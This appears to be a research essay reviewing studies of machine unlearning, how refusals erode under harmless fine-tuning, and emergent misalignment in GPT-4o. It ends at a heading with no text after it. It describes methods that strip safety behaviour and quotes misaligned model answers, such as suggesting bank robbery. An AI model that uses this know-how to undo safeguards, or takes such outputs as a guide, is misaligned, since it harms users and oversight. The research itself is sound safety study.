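*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal exactly. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but imagine a world where it was founded in 1949 and a model learned that instead. If unlearning has removed the fact, nobody could tell from the resulting weights which world the model came from. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, meaning how much one quantity reveals about another.

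A model's behaviour right after unlearning isn't enough to tell whether an ability is gone, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialised network that had copied the same outputs learned Korean at about the oracle's speed. They found the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

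So two models can give the same answers even though one retains something the other never had. In the honesty example, a damaged model and a model that was never honest may both score 34 on MASK but respond very differently to the same further training.

### Training on some facts and testing others

If researchers retrain a model on the facts they removed, they can't tell whether it recovered them or learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by unlearning all the facts, retraining the model on four fifths of them, and testing it on the remaining fifth. The model can't learn the tested facts from the retraining data, but retraining might undo a general tendency to withhold facts of that kind. If accuracy on the tested facts rises sharply, the model must have kept them through unlearning.

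One test used three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. The first raised the model's error on the facts, the second scrambled its internal activations, and the third trained it on wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, every method left most of the information in place. Retraining on 628 facts brought accuracy on 157 others to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining.

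That percentage needs to be compared with the recovery rate from guessing, because the questions were multiple choice. If the original model scores 60% and the retrained one 54%, the recovery rate is 90%, but guessing among four options would give a recovery rate of 42% (25/60).

Deeb and Roger also checked that the method finds knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model random birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to withhold some of them, so the information had to survive in the first half. Accuracy on the withheld birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after retraining on others. A failure to recover facts is weaker evidence and doesn't prove they were removed, because if a model hides each fact in a different place, exposing some may do nothing for the rest.

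The results were different when the model had learned random birthdays in ordinary fine-tuning. Two of the three unlearning methods left a recovery rate under 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays could reach 31.2% accuracy by training on some and guessing the others, so little or none of the knowledge seems to have survived those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one such dataset.

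Unlearning may remove a value that comes mostly from a short stage of post-training but only suppress one that was learned throughout pretraining. A regrowth test on Olmo 3's checkpoints could compare the two kinds of value.

### Recovery without the removed examples

A model can recover what researchers removed even when the retraining data contain none of it. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues showed this in *From Dormant to Deleted* using image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch as a control. They made a classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, and its accuracy on them fell to around 50%. They then trained it further on the pictures it was meant to keep. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. A classifier that had never seen those pictures stayed at about 50% through the same training.

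This comes close to re-formation, although the retained pictures did include other aeroplanes. Recovery also occurred when the forgotten pictures came from all ten classes. It was somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained pictures with new ones, so data from the original training seem to be especially good at restoring what the model learned alongside them.

*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports an even cleaner comparison, from a chess experiment on models with 9.7 million to 163 million parameters. Some of the models had learned to keep the king safe when in check, and researchers then made them unlearn the skill. When training resumed without any target moves for positions in check, the unlearned models reached a competence of 0.81 to 0.91 within 12 steps. Models that had never trained on such positions gained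 less than 0.03, so almost all of the recovery came from something the unlearned models had kept. A claim of regrowth needs this control, but the experiment measured a skill rather than a value.

Language models can recover knowledge in a similar way. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, cite a case in which an unlearned model's accuracy on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after it trained on five examples from the data it was meant to retain. Its accuracy before unlearning was 64.4%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such recoveries to syntax. If that is right, filtering training data by topic might not be enough to prevent it from restoring what was removed. Training on harmless customer-service replies might restore honesty partly because their syntax resembles that of the honest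 replies that researchers removed.

Unlearning may be easy to reverse because most methods barely move the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured how far each method moved a classifier's weights, and the methods that moved them least were generally the easiest to reverse. Adding random noise to all the weights and then retraining on the retained data made the forgetting much more durable but somewhat reduced accuracy. Similarly, the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes how one common method leaves a language model at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights can undo the unlearning.

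Removed knowledge doesn't always return, however. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) introduces an unlearning method called JensUn++ and finds that the removed knowledge did not resurface when models were trained further on harmless data, or when three models unlearned four topics one after another. Whether something returns therefore depends on the removal method as well as on how firmly the model held it. Two research teams could remove honesty from the same model in different ways and reach opposite conclusions about its stability.

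### Models that never had it

Withholding knowledge from the start works better than most attempts to remove it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The stricter filter discarded 8% to 10% of documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. Harmless training on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on the missing subject, but it quickly weakened the safeguards in models that had learned the material.

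Few researchers can afford to train a large model twice. Lee and colleagues offer distillation as a cheaper substitute, training a second network to copy the outputs of the first. When they distilled an unlearned model into a network with random weights, the copy also behaved as if the ability were gone, but it relearned the ability much more slowly than the unlearned model did, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never had it. Knowledge that doesn't show in the first network's outputs is unlikely to reach the copy.

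They also tried a compromise that starts from a blend of the old weights and random noise:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is the noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces. A higher α made the ability harder to relearn but required more training to restore everything else. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. In a more realistic test on Google's Gemma 2 2B, it slowed relearning but lowered the model's general knowledge score by 4.88% on average.

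The same technique could provide a control for a regrowth test. Researchers would remove honesty from a model, distil the result into a fresh network, and give both the same further training. Both would start with the same behaviour, so if honesty returned only in the original, something left in its weights would probably be responsible. However, the damaged model's outputs might still contain traces of honesty that the copy learns, so Lee and colleagues' finding that distillation works less well after poor unlearning applies here too.

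### Measuring savings

The advantage that a model keeps from earlier training can be put into a number, its savings:

savings = 1 − (examples to regain the behaviour) / (examples a never-trained model needs)

Suppose a damaged model needs 200 examples to become honest again and a comparable model that was never honest needs 1,000. The savings are 1 − 200/1,000, or 0.8, so most of what honesty requires was still in the weights. If the never-honest model needs only 210, the savings are about 0.05, and the damaged model has hardly any advantage. The damaged model needs 200 examples in both cases, so we can't tell from that number alone how much of its honesty remained.

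Deeb and Roger make this criticism of studies that report only how long relearning takes. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) gives an example using handwritten digits. After researchers refitted its last layer, a network that had never seen certain digits recognised 95.3% of them, compared with 97.5% for the original network after the same refit. An unlearned network's recovery to 95% would therefore not show that its forgetting was superficial, because a network trained only on the other digits can reach the same accuracy after a refit. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a related measure, how quickly a model relearns forgotten data, and an unlearning method that adds noise to slow relearning.

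Relearning can also take longer than learning from scratch. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports on networks that learned an artificial grammar with several levels of rules, then lost some of the rules in fine-tuning. In the earlier part of fine-tuning, the networks could relearn the higher-level rules faster than a network with random weights could learn them. The lowest-level rules, which are very easy to learn from scratch, took longer to relearn than to learn because training first had to undo their suppression. At every level, longer fine-tuning made relearning slower.

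Low savings may therefore mean that the value is gone, or that the removal left the model unusually hard to train, which some methods aim for. Researchers could check by measuring how fast the model learns something unrelated. The starting scores also need to match. In the chess experiment, the size of the unlearned models' advantage depended on how far the removal had lowered the skill, and a model that starts at 40 has less to regain than one that starts at 10.

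The measurement also needs to be repeated. If the counts of 200 and 210 can each vary by 20 from one run to the next, the savings could be anywhere between −0.16 and 0.22.

### Why values are harder to test than facts

Testing on held-out facts works because learning one birthday doesn't help a model guess another, whereas learning a value in one area can change how it behaves in others. If a model trains on honest answers about medicine and becomes honest about faulty products, it may have recovered its old honesty, or learned honesty from the medical examples and applied it more widely. Such generalisation is likely, given that training on wrong maths made Llama less honest on MASK. Deeb and Roger give the same reason why their test doesn't suit general abilities such as coding.

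Even on tests of facts, a model can improve without knowing the answers. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors, and its accuracy improved on questions about other invented authors. The model was older than the dataset, so it could not have known about these authors. Patterns in the questions must have helped it guess. The scoring method also mattered. After retraining, unlearned models regained their original accuracy when they chose the letter of an answer, but not always when researchers compared the probabilities of the answers' full text.

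The image classifiers had a similar problem with typical examples. A classifier that has never seen a particular ordinary picture of an aeroplane will usually recognise it anyway, so we learn nothing when a classifier recognises such a picture again after unlearning it. Much of honesty may be typical in this sense, because a model can learn it from almost any well-meant conversation.

Without a control model that was never honest, generalisation from new training can look like recovery of an earlier value. Suppose training on honest medical answers raises a damaged model's score for honesty about products from 30 to 50, and raises the control's from 30 to 48. Generalisation then explains 18 of the 20 points, and the other 2 might come from the earlier value.

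A control model that never learned honesty would be very hard to build by filtering training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained on data filtered for toxic text did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They speculate that filtering works for precise knowledge, which appears in few documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity or following a set of principles, which a model can show without knowing anything specific. Trained values are propensities, so a model that never had one might learn it from a handful of examples. The savings in relearning from having had the value before could then be small and unreliable, even if removal had only suppressed it.

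Researchers could start with an artificial value that has arbitrary details, like the charter that Baines and colleagues taught their ship-dispatching models. They could easily make a control model by leaving out the charter training. Suppose the charter had ten rules that nobody could guess from one another. Researchers could train the model to break all ten, retrain it to follow five, and test whether its decisions followed the other five, rather than whether it could recite them. If the model followed those rules again and the control didn't, it must have kept them. Because the charter is an unusual, rule-like value, the result might not carry over to honesty.

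### Safety and ability overlap

All of this assumes that researchers can remove a value without removing much else. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for subspaces, or sets of directions, that were specific to safety in the weights and activations of five Llama and Qwen models. The subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour, and prompts with different implications for safety activated overlapping representations. If no subspace is specific to safety, ablating one can't remove safety without affecting other behaviour.

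Chen and colleagues found that ten steps of harmful training broke Qwen's safety but left its maths and coding intact. This can be reconciled with Ponkshe and colleagues' result if the training only suppressed safe behaviour. A model can stop refusing harmful requests but keep everything it used to recognise them, because it needs much of the same understanding for ordinary work. Ponkshe and colleagues' result would then help explain why suppression is common and clean removal is rare.

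Overlap is a problem in simpler networks too. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026), several methods made an image classifier forget aquarium fish but noticeably lowered its accuracy on other kinds of fish. The paper's own method reduced training accuracy on aquarium fish to 0% while keeping accuracy high elsewhere, so overlap doesn't always prevent selective forgetting. However, checking the classes similar to aquarium fish is much easier than listing everything that shares representations with honesty.

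When removal damages other abilities, their recovery can look like the return of the value. Suppose ablation lowers a model's honesty score from 57 to 34 and its reading comprehension from 80 to 50. Training on ordinary text then raises comprehension to 75 and honesty to 50. The model may have become honest again, or it may now be able to follow the questions. Researchers could compare it with a copy in which they ablated random components until comprehension also fell to 50. They should also ask each model what it believes before every honesty test, as MASK does, and exclude questions where it no longer knows the truth.

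## Why fine-tuned models drift back toward earlier training

Companies often fine-tune a finished chatbot on their own data, such as legal questions or code. Even when the data has nothing to do with safety, the model often begins to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took aligned models that refused nearly all such requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the model then answered 85.7% of the harmful requests. The same amount of fine-tuning lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10%.

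A base model answers harmful requests, as Olmo's did, so a model that loses its refusals behaves more as it did after pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether the earlier training pulls the model back toward its old behavior or the model simply loses behavior that was learned recently and is easily disrupted. Nearly all the evidence is about refusal or the harmfulness of answers, not broader values.

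### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument for a pull towards earlier training, which they call elasticity. The paper won a Best Paper award in 2025 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

Ji and colleagues treat training as compression. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store it, so a token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Reducing the training error therefore amounts to storing the dataset in fewer bits. They picture a single model of limited size compressing three datasets at once: a very large one for pretraining, a much smaller one for alignment, and a still smaller one for the later fine-tuning that disturbs the model.

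According to their theorem, as the third dataset grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor roughly proportional to the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. If there is 1,000 times more pretraining data, then when the fit to pretraining text worsens by 0.001 bits per token, the fit to alignment text would worsen by about 1 bit per token.

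Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where each spring's stiffness represents the size of a dataset. The same force acts on both springs, so each stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. If one is 1,000 times stiffer than the other, it stretches by a millimetre when the other stretches by a metre.

The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, each weighted by its size, but fine-tuning normally uses only the new data. The theorem also assumes that the three datasets are unrelated and that the probabilities in each follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the main limitation of their theory.

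The derivation has a more serious problem with its direction. Suppose a model already fits the first two datasets combined as well as it can. A tiny change then can't improve the total, so any gain on one dataset must cancel a loss on the other:

N₁Δ₁ + N₂Δ₂ = 0

Here N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in the average number of bits per token. If N₁ is 1,000 times N₂, then Δ₂ is 1,000 times the size of Δ₁, as in the theorem. But the two changes have opposite signs, whereas in the theorem both fits get worse. The proof drops a term as large as the one it keeps. If the new data are unrelated to the other two datasets, the fit to the alignment data should improve slightly, because the new data make pretraining a little less dominant.

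So the size of a dataset affects how much the model's fit to it changes, but not whether the fit improves or worsens. Alignment will suffer if the new data push the model towards pretraining, but the theorem doesn't prove that they will, so the case for elasticity has to rest on experiments.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour.

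One experiment tested resistance by fine-tuning a base model, saving it at three points, and collecting each checkpoint's answers to a fresh set of prompts. The earlier checkpoints were then trained on the later ones' answers, and the later checkpoints on the earlier ones' answers. If models resist alignment, training backward should be easier than training forward and produce lower training error.

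In all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets, the error was lower going from a later checkpoint to an earlier one than going the other way. For Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the error was 0.159 going from the second checkpoint to the first and 0.202 going from the first to the second. But some gaps were tiny: on a dataset about truthfulness, the same model's error was 0.1719 going from the third checkpoint to the second and 0.1721 going from the second to the third.

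A pull towards pretraining is only one possible explanation. The later checkpoint's answers may be harder to predict, for instance because they are more varied, so any model trained on them would have a higher error, whichever checkpoint it started from. Training each checkpoint on its own answers would give a baseline for how predictable they are. The later checkpoint has also passed through the earlier one's state, so it may reproduce that state more easily, just as people relearn a song more easily than they learn a new one. This kind of savings (faster relearning of something learned before) would apply to any stage of training, not just pretraining.

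### More safe data, then a faster fall

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They ran a parallel test with positive and negative film reviews, and used Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B in both tests.

Models with more safe training started out safer, but once the unsafe training began, they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than models with less of it. After the initial drop, the decline slowed. Ji and colleagues interpret the drop as rebound and the slowdown as resistance, since by then the model is back near its pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text (2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens).

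Training on unsafe answers teaches unsafe behaviour, so it would make a model less safe even if nothing drew the model back to pretraining. The steeper drop also has ordinary explanations. Training changes a model most when the model gives the data low probability, and the safest model gives unsafe answers the lowest probability. Larger models tend to learn more from each example. These explanations account less easily for the models with the most safe training ending up less safe than the others, so that result is the best evidence for something more than ordinary learning.

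Ji and colleagues also reversed the order, training on negative reviews first and then on positive ones, and the models rebounded again. Good behaviour is therefore not the only kind that is fragile. However, the models had again learned the behaviour that returned from the second dataset.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain why both directions should rebound without giving pretraining any special role. Fine-tuning takes probability away from what the model currently says and gives it to what the data contain. In its simplest form, the part of the change that depends only on the model is

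rebound = −sA + (1 − s)B

where s is the probability of an aligned answer. A measures how concentrated the model's aligned answers are on a few wordings, and B measures the same for its other answers. With A and B both at 0.2, a model that is aligned 90% of the time has a rebound of −0.16, which pushes it away from alignment. A model that is aligned 10% of the time has a rebound of +0.16. If the first model's aligned answers are all much alike, so that A is 0.5, its rebound grows to −0.43.

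The second part of the change depends on the data and can strengthen the rebound or outweigh it. Huang and colleagues found the predicted reversals in tests that included safety and sentiment. In the safety tests, the rebound varied with the diversity of the fine-tuning data roughly as the formula predicts.

When A equals B, this rebound pushes the model towards an even split between aligned and other answers, regardless of where pretraining left it. A model pretrained to be safe 95% of the time and then aligned to 99% would be pushed in the same way as one that started at 10%. The experiments with unsafe data can't separate this effect from a pull towards pretrained behaviour.

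### When the later data are harmless

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, studied reversion when the later training data contain nothing harmful. They propose that long early stages of training establish a dominant region of behaviour, and that alignment moves the model only a short way out of it. Later fine-tuning on almost anything might then move the model partway back.

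To test this, they used the model's training history to define a reversion direction, which points from the aligned model's internal representations back towards a reference point that stands in for the dominant early behaviour. They then fine-tuned the model on harmless data and measured the cosine between the reversion direction and the direction in which its representations moved. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means opposite ones.

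The cosine between the movement and the reversion direction was 0.43 after the first update and 0.65 by step 20. Squaring the cosine gives the share of squared movement along that direction, which was roughly 18% at first and 42% by step 20. The alignment exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions in all 24 combinations of run and step checked.

Poppi and Lukas then blocked movement along this direction during fine-tuning. After 100 steps, the cosine was −0.21 instead of 0.65, and the model's rate of harmful behaviour was 8.5% instead of 19.0%. The model learned its new task almost as well as it did without the block. The drop in harmful behaviour is much stronger evidence than the cosine alone, because it shows that movement in this direction contributes to the harm.

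They claim only that the reversion direction is a cause of early reversion in their particular setup. They don't claim that it is the only direction that matters for safety, or that they observed the dominant region itself.

The comparison with random directions is also fairly weak. A network's representations usually change along a small number of directions, so many directions taken from its training would match later changes better than a random one. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*, used a better control, though on image classifiers. They trained two copies of a network on different second tasks, then trained both on the same images in the same order. In all eight combinations of network and dataset, each copy's later changes followed the directions set by its own second task more closely than those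 set by the other copy's. The later data were identical, so the difference must have come from the earlier training.

This supports the idea that a network's history shapes how it changes. It doesn't show that networks go backwards, because Deng and colleagues counted movement either way along the favoured directions.

Blocking one direction may also not work for long. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method meant to prevent emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow set of bad answers makes it misbehave more widely. The method penalised changes to the internal features involved, but the misalignment came back with extended training. The evidence suggested that it returned through other routes in the same layer that the penalty did not cover. The same could happen if Poppi and Lukas continued their training well beyond 100 steps.

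### Which harmless examples do the damage

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for individual examples that pull a model back towards its pretraining. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,000 examples from Dolly, a set of harmless instructions and answers. In one version they chose the examples that would change the weights most, and in another they chose examples near the middle of the range.

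Fine-tuning on examples that called for large changes did more damage. Qwen originally answered 2.1% of a set of harmful requests. That rose to 18.4% after fine-tuning on these examples, compared with 12.7% for random examples and 5.8% for those from the middle. The most damaging examples were often short-answer tasks, such as classifying a sentence, where the training answer was a word or two but the aligned model would have written a paragraph.

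Bach and colleagues also measured how far each model's outputs were from those of its pretrained and aligned versions. With the large-change examples, Qwen's distance was 0.14 from the pretrained version and 0.25 from the aligned one, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 with the middle examples. Qwen had therefore moved towards the pretrained version as well as away from the aligned one. Llama moved the same way, but even after the large-change examples it remained much closer to the aligned version (0.14) than to the pretrained one (0.51), so it would be a considerable exaggeration to say that Llama reverted to pretraining.

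They next compared individual examples with an explicit reversion direction in the weights:

r = θ_pretrained − θ_aligned

Adding r to the aligned model's weights would turn it back into the pretrained model. In Qwen's final layer, the large-change examples pushed the weights slightly more in this direction than the middle examples did, with cosines of 0.119 and 0.104 in one component. The gaps in Llama's final layer were only 0.002 and 0.004, and the middle layers of both models showed no effect. Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It is consistent with a pull towards pretraining, but the effect is so weak that the drift could well have other causes.

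The data themselves may be one of those causes. A dataset like Dolly has no harmful content, but every one of its thousands of requests is answered, so it might teach a model that an assistant always does what the user asks. The loss of refusal would then be partly relearning. Adding polite refusals of harmless requests, such as a request for tomorrow's lottery numbers, would help show how much of the loss comes from the lack of refusals in the data.

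### The geometry of alignment collapse

Safety could also collapse without any pull back towards earlier training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that aligned behaviour depends on a few directions in the weights where even small movements do a lot of damage. Learning maths doesn't require moving the weights in those directions, and fine-tuning may not do so at first, but the path of training curves and can later move them that way.

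They state three conditions for this. The model's sensitivity has to be concentrated in a small set of directions, the first fine-tuning updates have to avoid those directions almost entirely, and the curvature of the new task has to turn the path towards them. To see how fast the damage then grows, let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning error at the start, meaning the direction in which the error rises fastest. Training moves the weights against it. After a short time t, the weights have moved by about

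−t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g

The first term gives the initial direction of training, and the second gives the curvature of its path, since ∇g describes how the gradient changes across parameter space. If the initial direction avoids the sensitive directions, only the curvature moves the model along them, so that movement grows with t². Damage grows with the square of the movement, and therefore with t⁴. Doubling the amount of training multiplies the damage by 16. A developer who checked safety early on might therefore see almost no change shortly before it collapsed.

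The law applies only to early training. For simplicity, the proof assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned, though the paper extends the result to weaker conditions. If fine-tuning initially moves the model partly along the sensitive directions, damage grows with t² from the start.

Springer and colleagues tested parts of this account by fine-tuning two small models. Another model then rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them.

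| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 random instructions | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems harmed Qwen nearly as much as fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, but it harmed Llama much less. Springer and colleagues conclude that some damage is unavoidable, although Llama became no more harmful when fine-tuned with LoRA on the summaries or the maths problems.

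They also calculated how far each fully fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. This mostly separated the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but it worked much less well for LoRA. The calculation measures only where a model ended up. Directly measuring whether its path bent along the way would have taken too much compute, so the experiments support the idea of sensitive directions but don't test the fourth-power law.

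Guo and colleagues agree that safety depends on few directions, but they attribute the sharpness to harmless fine-tuning and argue that aligned models don't start out with it. In their measurements, alignment made the model about 100 times less sensitive in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then made the last layer 11.2 times more sensitive for safety, but only 1.2 times more sensitive for science questions.

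*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) offers a simpler explanation by treating the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the general tendency of neural networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Llama 2 and Mistral models answered more harmful requests after training on maths, code or the sentiment of film reviews, and the paper uses methods from research on forgetting to reduce this loss. This explanation doesn't require a pull towards pretraining, but it has to account for why models lose refusal so much faster than scientific knowledge.

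These accounts can all be partly true. The bend in the path could move a model in sensitive directions, one of which could point back towards pretraining. Refusal is a poor behaviour for telling the accounts apart. The base model didn't refuse harmful requests, so a fine-tuned model would answer them whether its safety training had broken or it had returned to an earlier state.

Researchers could test whether early training draws models back, or whether fragility or forgetting explains the drift, by comparing two models that behave alike but have opposite early training. Deng and colleagues used this design for image classifiers. One model would learn to comply during a long early stage, then to refuse during a short later one. The other would learn to refuse, then to comply, then to refuse again after a little more training. Both would then train on the same harmless data. They should lose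 their refusals at about the same rate if fragility or forgetting is responsible, but the second should keep its refusals longer if early training draws models back. Building safety into pretraining would create a similar contrast on a larger scale.

### Refusal is still in there

A model that starts answering harmful requests after fine-tuning may still have what made it refuse. Guo and colleagues measured which words each layer of a fine-tuned model favored as the model began its answer. The signal for refusing still grew stronger through the later layers, as it had before fine-tuning, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and ended up stronger. When they copied activations between the original and fine-tuned models, the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused.

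Refusals were correspondingly easy to restore. A few safety examples were enough, far less training than the model originally needed to learn to refuse. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without changing the weights. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly reports that a simple test on a model's activations can still pick out harmful requests after the model has become worse at refusing them.

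Safety training suppressed compliance without removing it, and the fine-tuning that brought compliance back did the same to refusal. The return of refusals after a handful of examples may not mean that the model was deeply committed to safety, since a hundred harmless examples had been enough to suppress them.

### What comes back unaided

These results create a problem for using regrowth as a sign of stability. Under harmless fine-tuning, models tend to return without help to their older behaviour, which they learned from far more data, while developers usually hope that the values they added late in training are the stable ones.

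Suppose developers train a flattering base model to be candid, which cuts flattery from 60% of its answers to 5%. A customer then fine-tunes it on spreadsheets, and flattery rises back to 40%. Because flattery has re-formed, by Goertzel's standard it comes much closer than candour to being a value the model has. That may well describe the model correctly, but a developer testing for stable values would want the opposite result.

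A value that returns may also come from an earlier training stage than researchers assume. Say a model's honesty score was 45 after pretraining and 57 after post-training, and ablation lowers it to 34. After training on harmless data, the score rises to 45, so the model has regained 11 of the 23 points it lost. To interpret that gain, researchers should give an undamaged copy the same training. If the copy falls from 57 to 45, both models are drifting towards their level after pretraining, and the honesty that post-training added hasn't regrown in either. If the copy stays at 57, the harmless data doesn't reduce honesty, and the damaged model's gain is better evidence that something in its weights is restoring the value.

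## Do aligned values return after they are trained out?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, shows up in many kinds of situation, so it looks more like the loss of a value than the loss of refusals does. Researchers have since trained such models to behave well again, and their experiments come closer than most to testing whether aligned behaviour grows back.

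In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by using wrong advice instead of code, on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Wang and colleagues tested their models with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power didn't count by itself. The test therefore measures openly bad answers in conversation, which covers less than a trained value but more than refusal.

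### Restoring alignment with good examples

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. After 35 steps on health advice, 0.5% were misaligned. The health advice therefore worked almost as well as secure code, even though it was unrelated to the code that had caused the misalignment.

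Each step used four examples, for a total of 140, although the paper reports 120 in one place and 200 in another. Even 200 is only about 3% of the number of examples that caused the damage.

The recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests. After 180 steps, every kind of misbehaviour was rarer, but some kinds were still more common than in the original model. The model retrained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from the same subject as the original training reverse it more effectively, while good examples from another subject mainly stop its effects from spreading.

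This recovery falls between relearning and re-formation. Every correct health answer shows an assistant trying to help, which is part of the behaviour that returned. But health advice doesn't teach a model what to do as ruler of the world, so the model must have generalized from one to the other.

The source of the good examples may matter too. Wang and colleagues generated their correct answers with GPT-4o, so the damaged model was probably learning from text in its own former style. In a preliminary experiment, they trained an undamaged GPT-4o on harmless data written by people, and it became slightly incoherent and misaligned within 5 to 10 steps. A better test of whether values grow back would use text in which no assistant appears, such as encyclopedia articles.

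### The characters inside the model

To find out why narrow training has such broad effects, Wang and colleagues compared the model's activations before and after the training. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that had become more active. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

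Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including nasty ones. Bad advice is more likely to come from a nasty character than from a helpful assistant, so training on bad advice strengthens the nasty character and makes its other behaviour more likely too.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features that had become less active. The feature whose activity dropped most responds to explanatory writing on the web. In conversations, it is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns. When the researchers boosted this "assistant persona" feature, misaligned and incoherent answers each fell below 1% in all the damaged models.

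Boosting a feature doesn't change a model's weights, so the damaged models must still have been able to act as good assistants. This is strong evidence that the bad training had suppressed this behaviour without removing it. It isn't evidence of regrowth, because the behaviour would disappear once the researchers stopped boosting the feature.

Turning down the assistant features in the original model did little to make it malicious, whereas boosting the toxic feature easily made it malicious. The follow-up therefore describes the assistant features as protective and the toxic ones as drivers of misalignment. Someone who ablated only the protective features might see little change and conclude that the model's good behaviour was very stable, even though the model had become easier to corrupt.

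A model can score well and still have this kind of damage. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the models still gave no misaligned answers, but the toxic feature was already clearly more active. A realigned model could likewise give normal answers while the feature remains above its old level. Researchers testing for full recovery should measure the feature as well as the answers.

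### Did the old character survive?

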